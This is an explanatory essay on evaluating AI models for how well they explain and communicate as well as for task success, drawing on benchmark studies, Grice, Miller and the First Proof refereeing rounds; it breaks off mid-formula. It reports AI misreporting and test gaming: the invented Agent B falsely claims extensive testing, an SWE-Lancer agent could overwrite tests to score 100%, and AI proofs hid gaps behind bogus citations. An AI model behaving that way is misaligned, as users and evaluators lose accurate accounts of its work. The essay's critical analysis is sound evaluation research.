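# Evaluating Explanation and Communication Alongside Task Success in AI Models

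## What does a benchmark leave out when it grades only the outcome?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's responses. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a program scores each reply by comparing the model's final number with an answer key. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores influence which models companies adopt and which problems researchers work on. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces this influence to 1987, when poor results on a speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency helped bring on a 25-year slump in AI research. Results on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped end it in 2012.

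Most benchmarks use outcome grading, which scores a model only by whether its final answer, code or resulting state passes a check. They do not grade how the model explains its result, so it gets the same score whether it warns clearly that one step of an argument is shaky or mentions this only on the third page. This omission matters most to people who cannot redo the work themselves and must rely on the model's account.

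### Four ways to check an outcome

The most common check compares the model's answer with a reference answer. A program either tests whether the two strings are identical or searches for the reference within a longer reply. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used it as the only measure.

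Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent (a model that plans and uses tools over many steps) receives a bug report from a real software project and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests.

Other agents operate websites, databases or a whole desktop. After the agent finishes, a program checks whether, for example, the right flight is in the booking system or the right file is in the folder. Mathematics allows a stricter check when the model writes its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle. The software then verifies every step against the rules of logic. Somebody must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but a proof that passes has no gaps.

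Evaluators have good reasons to like checks that grade only the outcome. A test suite costs almost nothing to rerun, gives the same result for the same output, and doesn't depend on a grader's taste. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on outcomes alone, but grants that the practice is simple and scalable and looks objective.

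The same qualities make the checks useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a number (the reward), and training makes the high-earning attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, sums up the approach as checking the destination and skipping the path: for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right method, but a program can recognise the right answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents, training looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

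$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is the model's response and $y^*$ the reference answer. The second term is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For a mathematics problem, "verify" returns 1 if the final answer in $y$ matches $y^*$ and 0 if it does not. The explanation leading up to that answer can be lucid or unreadable, and the first term stays the same.

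The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, almost entirely on outcomes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that its rewards depended on a correct final answer and a simple response format, with no constraint on the reasoning. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the starting model, which had learned from text in both languages, so the reward probably did not cause it. But the reward did not discourage it either, and the team had to add readable examples and a reward for consistent language to produce the released model, DeepSeek-R1.

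### Two notes on one bug fix

An invented case makes the gap concrete. A shop's billing program splits invoices into monthly instalments. A customer who owes 100 euros over three months gets three bills for 33.33, and a cent goes missing. Two coding agents, A and B, each receive the bug report. They happen to write the same patch, which adds any leftover cents to the last bill. Both patches pass every test in the suite. Agent A then leaves this note for the shop's owner:

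> The last instalment now includes any leftover cents, so the instalments add up to the invoice total. I did not test refunds or currencies without cents, such as yen. Your accounting export may reject invoices with unequal instalments, so I suggest testing it before the next monthly run.

Agent B writes:

> I have completely overhauled the instalment logic so that billing is accurate and reliable in every scenario. The new design handles all edge cases and works with your existing systems. I have tested it extensively and confirmed that it is ready for production, so you can deploy it with full confidence.

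When two agents submit the same patch, a test suite gives them the same score whatever their notes contain, because it evaluates only the patch. Adding more tests would not change this, since they would run on the same patch and return the same results for both agents.

The two notes, however, leave the owner in different positions. After reading Agent A's note, the owner spends ten minutes trying the export and learns whether it accepts unequal bills. If it does, the owner has only lost ten minutes and worried a little. After reading Agent B's note, the owner can believe it and perhaps discover the problem when the export fails at the end of the month. Or the owner can distrust it and read the code line by line, which is the work the owner wanted to hand over. Agent B also falsely claims that refunds were tested and calls a one-line change an "overhaul". An owner who notices this will have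 trouble knowing whether to believe Agent B the next time it writes "production-ready".

Some users rely almost entirely on an agent's running account to know what it is doing. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces NeXUI, a benchmark for agents that operate software on behalf of visually impaired people. WebArena, an older benchmark of web tasks, checks whether the agent has brought a website into the required state. NeXUI requires the agent to explain each action as it happens, so that a person who cannot see the screen can follow. In one task, the agent must fill in a payment, then stop before pressing the last button and ask whether to continue. A benchmark that checked only whether the payment was completed would count this required pause as a failure.

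### The parts of communicative quality

Communicative quality is how well a model's words serve their reader. It can be split into five components: clarity, selection and emphasis, fit to the reader, honest confidence, and attribution. The split is useful because a response can do well on one component and badly on another. Most of the components draw on older work on how people talk and explain things.

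In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) treated conversation as a cooperative activity with a shared purpose and sorted what partners expect of each other into four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say nothing they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be brief and orderly while avoiding obscurity and ambiguity (Manner). Grice compared these to expectations in practical work. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six, and a baker who needs sugar does not expect salt.

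Clarity is mostly Grice's Manner, which means the reader can follow the text without guessing at what it means. Honest confidence is part of Quality, specifically the demand for evidence, and it requires a model to sound exactly as sure as its evidence allows. Grice saw that a speaker may be unable to give all the information the listener wants without going beyond the evidence. Agent A handles this conflict in the usual way, by reporting where its evidence stops. Grice also suggested that Quality might rank above the other maxims. People judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than a lying one, and perhaps the other maxims apply only once the listener can assume the speaker is truthful.

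Selection and emphasis concern which facts a writer includes and which come first. The maxims of Quantity and Relation partly cover this, but research on explanation covers it more fully. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and identified several findings that AI researchers had mostly overlooked. One is that explanations are contrastive. A person who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Explanations are also selective, because people pick one or two causes from a very large number and do not expect the complete list.

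A statement can be true and causally relevant and still be a poor explanation. Miller's example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Oxygen in the atmosphere was certainly a cause and the faulty seal only a likely one, but the seal is the better explanation because the listener already knows about the oxygen. Likewise, the shop's owner wants to know why the bills came to 99.99 instead of 100. The answer is rounding, and a description of the invoice module would not answer the question even if every sentence in it were correct.

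Leaving details out of an explanation can make the reader's understanding less accurate, though. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which participants received explanations of why a music service had recommended certain songs. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave participants the most accurate understanding of how the system worked, but they also required more effort. There is no general rule for how much to include, and it depends on the reader.

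That dependence is the third component, fit to the reader. Miller calls explanation social, meaning that the explainer chooses words and facts based on what the other person already seems to know. Agent A's note suits a shop owner, but a programmer who maintains the billing code would want the name of the function and, if the shop has never sold anything in Japan, perhaps nothing about yen.

Attribution, or crediting the earlier work a solution relies on, fits Grice's maxims least well. A citation gives the reader evidence, which falls under Quality. But a writer also owes credit to people outside the conversation, whom the maxims don't cover.

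A program can't grade any of the five components by matching strings. Evaluators who want to grade them usually write a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points, for marking each response. To save labour, they may use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used AI judges for at least part of the score, and only 13.0% used human ratings.

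### Does the test measure what its makers claim?

Whether ignoring the note is a mistake depends on what the test's makers say they are measuring. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. The billing tests may be fine as a measure of whether models write correct patches, since the notes are irrelevant to that. But if the developer presents the same score as a measure of how good a software assistant the model is, the test is incomplete, because telling people what changed is part of an assistant's job.

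Outcome validity is narrower. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define it as the requirement that a positive result truly indicates success at the task. They pair it with task validity, which holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. In the billing example, outcome validity could be perfect, because the tests correctly show that the cent is back where it belongs.

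Bean and colleagues examined construct validity across the field. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing by keyword, which left 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions on each article, about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

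Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. These figures call for some caution because two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences.

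Of the review's eight recommendations, the most relevant to explanation is to identify the sub-components of an ability and measure them separately. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed targeted an ability with several parts. "Helping someone with software" surely has several, and unit tests measure only one of them. The reviewers apply similar reasoning to GSM8K, which they judge a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are wary only when people treat its results as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

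*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a benchmark's name is a weak guide to what it measures. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but this pattern often did not hold. Rankings on one well-known test of social bias resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. The study excluded benchmarks that need human graders or more than one turn of conversation, so it provides little evidence about tests in which communication would count.

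Zhu and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks for AI agents that major developers use or that have won conference awards. They wrote a checklist based on their findings, known problems and their own experience. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the flaws they suspected. Seven of the ten had problems with outcome validity, seven with task validity, and all ten with how they reported results.

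Some outcome checks pass work that should fail. SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% by replacing them with a statement that 1 equals 1. KernelBench, a test of low-level code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Checks can also reject correct work. Websites changed after the checks for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, were written, and this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

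*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that, for checks of this kind, a failure is evidence that the solution is wrong, but a pass shows only that no check caught a mistake. This asymmetry underlies several of these cases. The problem has persisted since the checklist appeared. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, found with an automated auditing tool. Repairing all of them would make scores more trustworthy as measures of the outcome, but it wouldn't help the shop's owner, because none of the checklist's items on outcome validity concerns what the agent tells the user about its work.

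### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues propose a broader remedy, which is for evaluators to read the agent's log of its instructions, reasoning, actions and final submission. They argue that a pass or a fail cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. An agent that fixed a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the real fix from the project's history. An agent that fails over a typing error scores zero, the same as one that deletes a whole branch of the code. Even a sound result may be of little use, as when maintainers would refuse to merge a patch that passes the tests.

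*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, which found that in 27% to 78% of reported successes, the agent reached the correct end state but broke the required procedure along the way.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut, and the record of the checklist and the later audit supports them. They also answer the objection that only success matters, not how an agent achieves it. They argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour in later use, and that a lucky or reckless success is a poor predictor of that behaviour.

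The last objection is harder to dismiss. Logs can run to millions of words, so in practice AI judges read them with rubrics, and the judges need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished text is far easier than carrying out the task, and they want evaluators to compare the judge's labels with human ones on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. Their reasoning seems right for a question like "did the agent delete the database?", which a person can answer by checking. It is less reassuring for "is this note clear?", because two careful people may disagree.

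The user reads the agent's note, not its log, and an agent can work carefully for three hours and still write a note like Agent B's. But an evaluator who has both can check which tests Agent B had run before it wrote "extensive testing".

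## Can the quality of an explanation be separated from its correctness?

Giving Agent B's note its own mark treats the writing and the work as two different things. This raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a correct solution can have a bad explanation, and a wrong solution a good one, at least in principle. A small example can settle this. The second is whether good solutions and good explanations usually go together in practice. Answering this requires data, such as the separate marks that referees give in First Proof, a project that tests AI models on unpublished research problems. The third is whether a grader can mark one without letting the other sway the mark. Experiments that vary the wording of an answer but keep its content fixed can test whether style sways graders.

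### One claim, four explanations

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Suppose a twelve-year-old pupil asks why. This answer is right and clear:

> You can turn a square with k dots on each side into the next square by adding k dots along the right-hand side, k along the top and one in the corner. That takes 2k + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. So if you start with one dot and add 3, then 5, then 7, you get the next square each time. After n odd numbers, the square has n dots on each side.

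This one is right and obscure:

> Let $S=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(2k+1)$ and let $\sigma(k)=n-1-k$, an involution of $\{0,\dots,n-1\}$. Then $2S=\sum_{k}\left[(2k+1)+(2\sigma(k)+1)\right]=2n^2$, whence the claim.

Every step in the proof is correct, and the idea is simple. If you write the first n odd numbers in a row and again in reverse order underneath, each column adds up to 2n. There are n columns, so the two rows together make 2n², and one row makes n². The pupil will not get this idea from the symbols, though a mathematician would find them clear enough and perhaps a little too formal.

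The following answer is wrong and clear:

> One dot is a square. Whenever you add an odd number of dots to a square, you get the next square, because the new dots split evenly between two sides with one left over for the corner. So after n odd numbers, the square has n dots on each side.

The answer reaches a true conclusion for a false reason. Adding three dots to a square of four gives seven, which is not a square. New dots fill the border of a k-by-k square only if there are exactly 2k + 1 of them, and the answer leaves out that count.

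For an answer that is wrong and obscure, take the one in symbols and change a single definition:

> Let $S=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(2k+1)$ and let $\sigma(k)=n-k$, an involution of $\{0,\dots,n-1\}$. Then $2S=\sum_{k}\left[(2k+1)+(2\sigma(k)+1)\right]=2n^2$, whence the claim.

Now σ sends 0 to n, which is outside the set, and each bracket sums to 2n + 2 instead of 2n. A pupil who could not follow the correct version will not notice the mistake.

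Outcome grading gives all four answers the same score because they all end with the true formula. Their arguments cover every combination of right or wrong and clear or obscure, so a grader who reads them can't infer one mark from the other. Still, clear writing makes an error easier to find, since a pupil who understands the false rule about odd numbers can test it on four dots and see it fail. It also makes the error more convincing to a pupil who doesn't test the rule.

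In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics research papers at once. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, credits them with "some tremendous ideas" but calls them "atrociously written", objects to their poor attribution, and says some are wrong. These are separate complaints, and a single score would not distinguish them.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports an even clearer case. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI assistance, proved a result about the equations of an ideal fluid. They described the first draft as the worst mathematical writing they had ever seen. Yet within weeks of that draft, Buckmaster gave the mathematician Terence Tao a good explanation of the main ideas in a half-hour phone call.

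### Faults that count on both sides

Some faults are harder to classify as faults of explanation or of correctness. Suppose the answer about dots had only stated that 2k + 1 new dots turn one square into the next, without describing where they go. A mathematics teacher could still follow it, but the pupil would have to work out the placement, and a grader would call the omission a fault of explanation. If filling the gap takes an idea that the text doesn't supply, though, the argument is incomplete as well. How much a skipped step lowers each mark depends on how hard the step is and who is reading.

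A misplaced "clearly" is worse. Suppose a writer works out the first four sums and continues, "Clearly, the pattern goes on for ever." It does go on for ever, but that is the whole theorem, and the writer hasn't proved it. The content mark has to drop, and so does the exposition mark, because "clearly" encourages readers to speed up at the one place where they should slow down. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, mentions papers, evidently prepared with a chatbot, that contained obvious mistakes, and then asks to whom they were obvious. Whenever a proof says "clearly", a grader could likewise ask to whom the step is clear.

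Confidence that the evidence does not support also counts against both the quality of an explanation and its correctness. Suppose a model uses a computer to add up the first n odd numbers for every n up to a million and reports that this proves the formula. The formula is true, but the report is false because checking a million cases does not prove the formula for every n. The same kind of evidence can mislead. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who tested only the first forty values and announced a law would have been wrong. To catch this fault, a grader has to compare what the writer claims with what the writer actually checked, as with Agent B's claim of extensive testing.

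### Must a good explanation be true?

Some philosophers would say the false answer about dots isn't a good explanation in any sense, because they think understanding requires truth. A pupil who believes a false reason doesn't understand why the sums are squares, however satisfied the pupil feels. Jonathan Kvanvig defended a moderate version of this view in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), in which a person can understand a subject despite being wrong about minor points, but not central ones. If this is right, an explanation has to be correct before a grader can credit it with explaining anything.

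Catherine Elgin replies, most fully in *True Enough* (2017), that science is full of falsehoods that help people understand. The ideal gas model treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the model shows why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. A grader who deducted a point for every untrue sentence would penalize a good physics textbook for using such models.

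Elgin's argument is persuasive about gases, but it doesn't justify the false answer about dots. The size of a gas molecule hardly matters to the question, so the gas model can leave it out. The pupil, however, does need to know whether any odd number will do. A simplification is harmless if the explanation would still work with the detail restored, but the rule about odd numbers would not.

A grader can handle the dispute more easily by separating two meanings of "good explanation". It can mean an explanation that gives the reader understanding, which seems to require that its central claims be true. It can also mean good exposition, where a solution is written up well for its reader. Kvanvig's view still allows a mark for exposition, since a false argument can be orderly, brief and suited to a twelve-year-old.

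Elgin's point has more effect on the content mark. A doctor who tells a patient that antibiotics kill bacteria ignores the drugs that only stop bacteria multiplying. The statement is true enough for a patient with a sore throat, but it would be an error in a pharmacology exam. So correctness also depends a little on the reader and the purpose, though understanding depends on them much more and comes in degrees. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, quoted by Gamburd, called seeing why a theorem holds "enlightenment" and observed that, unlike truth, it is not easily formalised.

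### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston judges mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people understand and think more clearly, rather than by a quota of theorems. He draws on his own early work on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. His proofs were sound, but he wrote them up in a style that few outsiders could absorb, and readers lacked what they needed to continue the work. Other mathematicians left the field, although much remained to be done. In later work, Thurston put more effort into helping others learn the ideas.

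In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar case against AI companies. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao signed and posted, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The signatories explain that a solution to a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually teach. They complain that companies now announce solutions too hastily to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

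Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, explains the danger with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Marilyn Strathern popularised this wording in 1997, and the idea goes back to Charles Goodhart's 1975 study of British monetary policy. In mathematics, solving a hard problem usually meant inventing a technique, and a group of researchers would form around it, train students in it and write textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a good measure of progress on these other goals too. A company that pursues only solved problems can raise that number without producing the technique, the students or the textbooks. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to separate these goals, because generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory and because the industry has a financial incentive to pursue achievements it can benchmark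 and quote.

Any link between correctness and clarity in human papers reflects how human authors work, and it may not carry over to a model that developers trained for only one of the two. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof describes AI mistakes that no human who knew what the words meant would make. Fluent technical language is some evidence of a human author's competence, but Abouzaid's experience suggests that it is weaker evidence of a model's.

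Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the medallists' account a "feel-good fairy-tale" and argues that mathematicians have always valued the first proof of a theorem above a nicer proof or a beautiful exposition. Bessis lends support to this claim in *The fall of the theorem economy*, joking that in the profession "expository work counts negative" and quoting G. H. Hardy on the scorn that people who make things feel for people who explain them. But Zibrowius's objection is about what mathematicians rewarded. The argument from Goodhart's law requires only that understanding came along with the proofs, and it may have done so even if mathematicians rewarded only the proofs.

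The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers declined to sign for a different reason. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He does not want to tell the latter that their temperament is wrong. This is a good reason for evaluators to report content and exposition separately, so that readers who care mostly about one can apply their own weights.

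Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. This comes close to treating exposition as a luxury for people who only want to use a result. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, since people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Gamburd adds that ordinary trust in unread proofs resembles trust in a promissory note, because any trained reader could in principle read them. Nguyen is right that mathematicians work this way, even with theorems they haven't checked, but the practice depends on somebody being able to explain the theorem when it matters.

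### From solving to teaching

Tao asks what mathematicians want when they solve problems, and answers in five steps, each fixing a failure in the one before. If the goal is to solve as many problems as possible, people will produce masses of false proofs, like the proofs of famous conjectures that mathematicians get by email. So Tao adds verification. But a proof can pass every check without anyone understanding it. The Erdős problems database, an online collection of research questions, already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to verify them. So Tao adds clear communication. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and use it in their own work. Finally, they make it canonical by restating it in its natural generality, replacing the first proof with the right one, and putting it into the textbooks.

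An evaluator can test solving, verification and communication soon after a model writes a proof, by examining the text and watching people read it. Digestion and reaching a canonical form may take years, and Tao stresses that authors and their tools cannot bring about acceptance alone, so a score for exposition is at best a prediction of how well a result will spread.

Tao would also treat a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification. He is proposing an extra condition for publication. Failing that condition doesn't make a proof false, so explanation and correctness can still be marked separately.

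Graders might easily miss one way the forecast can go wrong. According to Tao, current AI models write with nearly flawless grammar but often dwell on trivialities and hurry past the most novel part. Better training could remove that habit and still leave a proof "too slickly written", so that hard and routine steps look equally easy. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this natural friction and values it because it shows readers where to slow down. In a related point about checking, *Large Language Models in Math* says that a human proof usually has only a few places where an error is likely.

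Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he annotated in frustration as a young man and from which he eventually learned how Bourgain thought. One very gifted reader's experience is weak evidence in favor of difficult prose, and many other readers may have given up. A writer can also mark a hard step in a smooth sentence, such as "The next count is the whole proof, so check it." Tao's warning is best read as one about emphasis. The false answer about dots would score well on a rubric that rewards flowing prose, but not on one that rewards a text for identifying its difficult step.

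### Will rewriting cure bad write-ups?

Gamburd attributes the most optimistic view of AI write-ups to Gowers, who regards them as "almost certainly a temporary annoyance". Gowers finds AI proofs badly written but readable. In Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. András Juhász, in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also in Proofs and Prompts, adds that a checkable, human-readable proof can be studied and generalised even when an AI has written it.

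The telephone call about the ideal fluid supports Gowers, since a dreadful draft evidently did not prevent a good explanation. Gamburd suspends judgment because of another case. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of real fluids, can break down in finite time. It came with 616,000 lines of Lean code. Nine days later, Peter Constantin and two colleagues published the first paper about the construction. They reported using Claude and ChatGPT most heavily for "deciphering the statements of the OpenAI paper". This case can support either side, because the three experts needed AI to work out what the paper claimed, but with that help they did so in just over a week.

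The four answers about odd numbers show how far rewriting can go. An editor can make the correct but obscure symbols clear by replacing them with two rows of numbers, one forwards and one backwards. With the faulty symbols, the same change gives columns that add up to 2n + 2, so the proof itself needs fixing. A careless editor, or a model that tends to produce smooth prose, may write 2n anyway, which makes the answer clear but wrong. Rewriting alone can fix only faults of exposition. Supplying a missing argument requires more mathematics, and correcting an exaggerated claim of certainty requires knowing what the author checked.

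Gowers worries more that the people who would have digested the new proofs will no longer want to become mathematicians. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving them academic credit for a "motivated explanation", comparable to the credit for solving an open problem. A group of mathematicians at Caltech has already redesigned one event around new proofs of old theorems. Both plans give credit for explaining results that someone else has already proved, so they rely on the separation between explanation and correctness that the dots illustrate.

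### Two marks with some faults in common

Correctness and exposition are therefore partly separable, and an evaluation can give a mark for each. The content mark covers whether the claims are true enough for their purpose and whether the argument supports the conclusion. The exposition mark covers whether the intended reader can follow the argument, find the hard step and tell how sure the writer is. Graders need to know who that reader is. Otherwise one may imagine a pupil and another a professor, and they may disagree about whether the writer should have skipped a step, even if they agree on what the text says.

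A hidden gap, a "clearly" in place of a proof and an unsupported "this proves" should lower both marks. But shared deductions make the marks rise and fall together. Suppose that a solution loses $c$ points for faults of content alone, $e$ points for faults of exposition alone, and a further $s$ points on both marks for shared faults. If the three quantities vary independently from one solution to the next, the correlation between the marks is

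$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\sqrt{\left(\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(s)\right)\left(\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Var}(s)\right)}}$$

When all three vary equally, the correlation is 0.5. A researcher who saw this might conclude that models which reason well also write well, or that good style had swayed the graders, even though the scoring rule alone produced the correlation. Deducting each shared fault only once would avoid this, but then a proof with "clearly" in place of its main argument could get full marks for exposition. It is better to deduct shared faults from both scores and have graders label them, so that a researcher can recalculate the correlation without them.

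## What happens when research proofs get separate marks for correctness and exposition?

First Proof has come closest to marking correctness and exposition separately on real research. Its founders, a group of mathematicians, held three rounds in 2026. They gave no grades in February, one overall verdict per proof in June, and three separate marks per proof in October.

### From no grades to a single verdict

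In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions from fields such as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra. They had answered each one in about five pages or less but had never put the answers online, so no model could have learned them in training. They invited everyone to try the questions with an AI system and released their own solutions about a week later. They set no grading scheme and said the list was not yet a benchmark. A question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read every response. Mathematicians discussed the submissions informally, and nobody verified how much human help had gone into them.

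For the June round, First Proof ran the tests itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a process much like journal refereeing. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem directly, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models repeatedly to plan, check and revise work. The editors hid the systems' identities behind animal names, and 30 specialists refereed the 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. Every referee recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The editors settled on one for each solution and counted the first two verdicts as passes. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data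 and formal grading by mathematicians.

The referees gave most weight to correctness and commented on exposition and citations in their reports. Some asked where the boundaries between categories lay. The editors replied that a correct and comprehensible solution should never rank below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations, so bad writing could lower such a solution by at most one step on the scale.

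ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness that a UCLA team had built on the same model gave similar solutions to a problem in computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate in principle. ChatGPT's solution cost $13 and the harness's cost $189. Both failed to credit earlier work that uses a similar technique, and both received "minor revisions", but the referees rated their exposition differently. They judged ChatGPT's exposition the best of the four and perhaps slightly better than that of a typical human proof. They found the harness's version so pedantic that they sometimes lost the train of thought. It proved statements that no mathematician would stop to prove, and its overview didn't help. The two notes on one bug fix differed in a similar way, but here the readers were experts.

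ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, also solved this problem. Halfway through the proof, it outlined its strategy for the rest, and one referee called the outline "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The same referee still recommended a rating of "essentially flawless", because no step depended on the outline. But the outline could have misled a reader about the proof's main idea.

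Missing attribution affected the single verdict even less. Richard Schwartz had adapted the second problem from a theorem about Möbius bands (strips of paper with a half twist) in his own 2025 paper. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both followed that paper so closely that they reused its labels B, T, D and H, and neither cited it. Both solutions got "minor revisions", although Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's at once if a human had submitted it.

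So the same verdict could refer to a slip in the mathematics or to something close to plagiarism. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates all the June verdicts. Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, five as essentially flawless and twelve with minor revisions. Of the referees' 28 recommendations for minor revisions, 17 concern citations and 11 concern errors or gaps in the mathematics. Three referees unanimously judged ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation essentially flawless, even though it left out a relevant reference.

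The written reports were more informative than the verdicts. Referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes saying only that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Tao complains of the same habit. In one case, it hid a gap in a proof. On a probability problem, the UCLA harness presented two essential lemmas as consequences of published work, but neither seems to be in the papers it cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. All three referees recommended rejection. The bad citation took the place of a missing argument, so it had to count against correctness as well as attribution.

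### Three marks for each proof

According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about thirty referees in the October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each answer. The round again used ten unpublished problems, now with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Five systems took part, each with 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help.

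Jiang and colleagues report that the correctness scale ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct if its referees' average was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing scored 0. First Proof introduced the negative marks to discourage wrong submissions. Suppose that a right proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a system has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected score is

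$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1,$$

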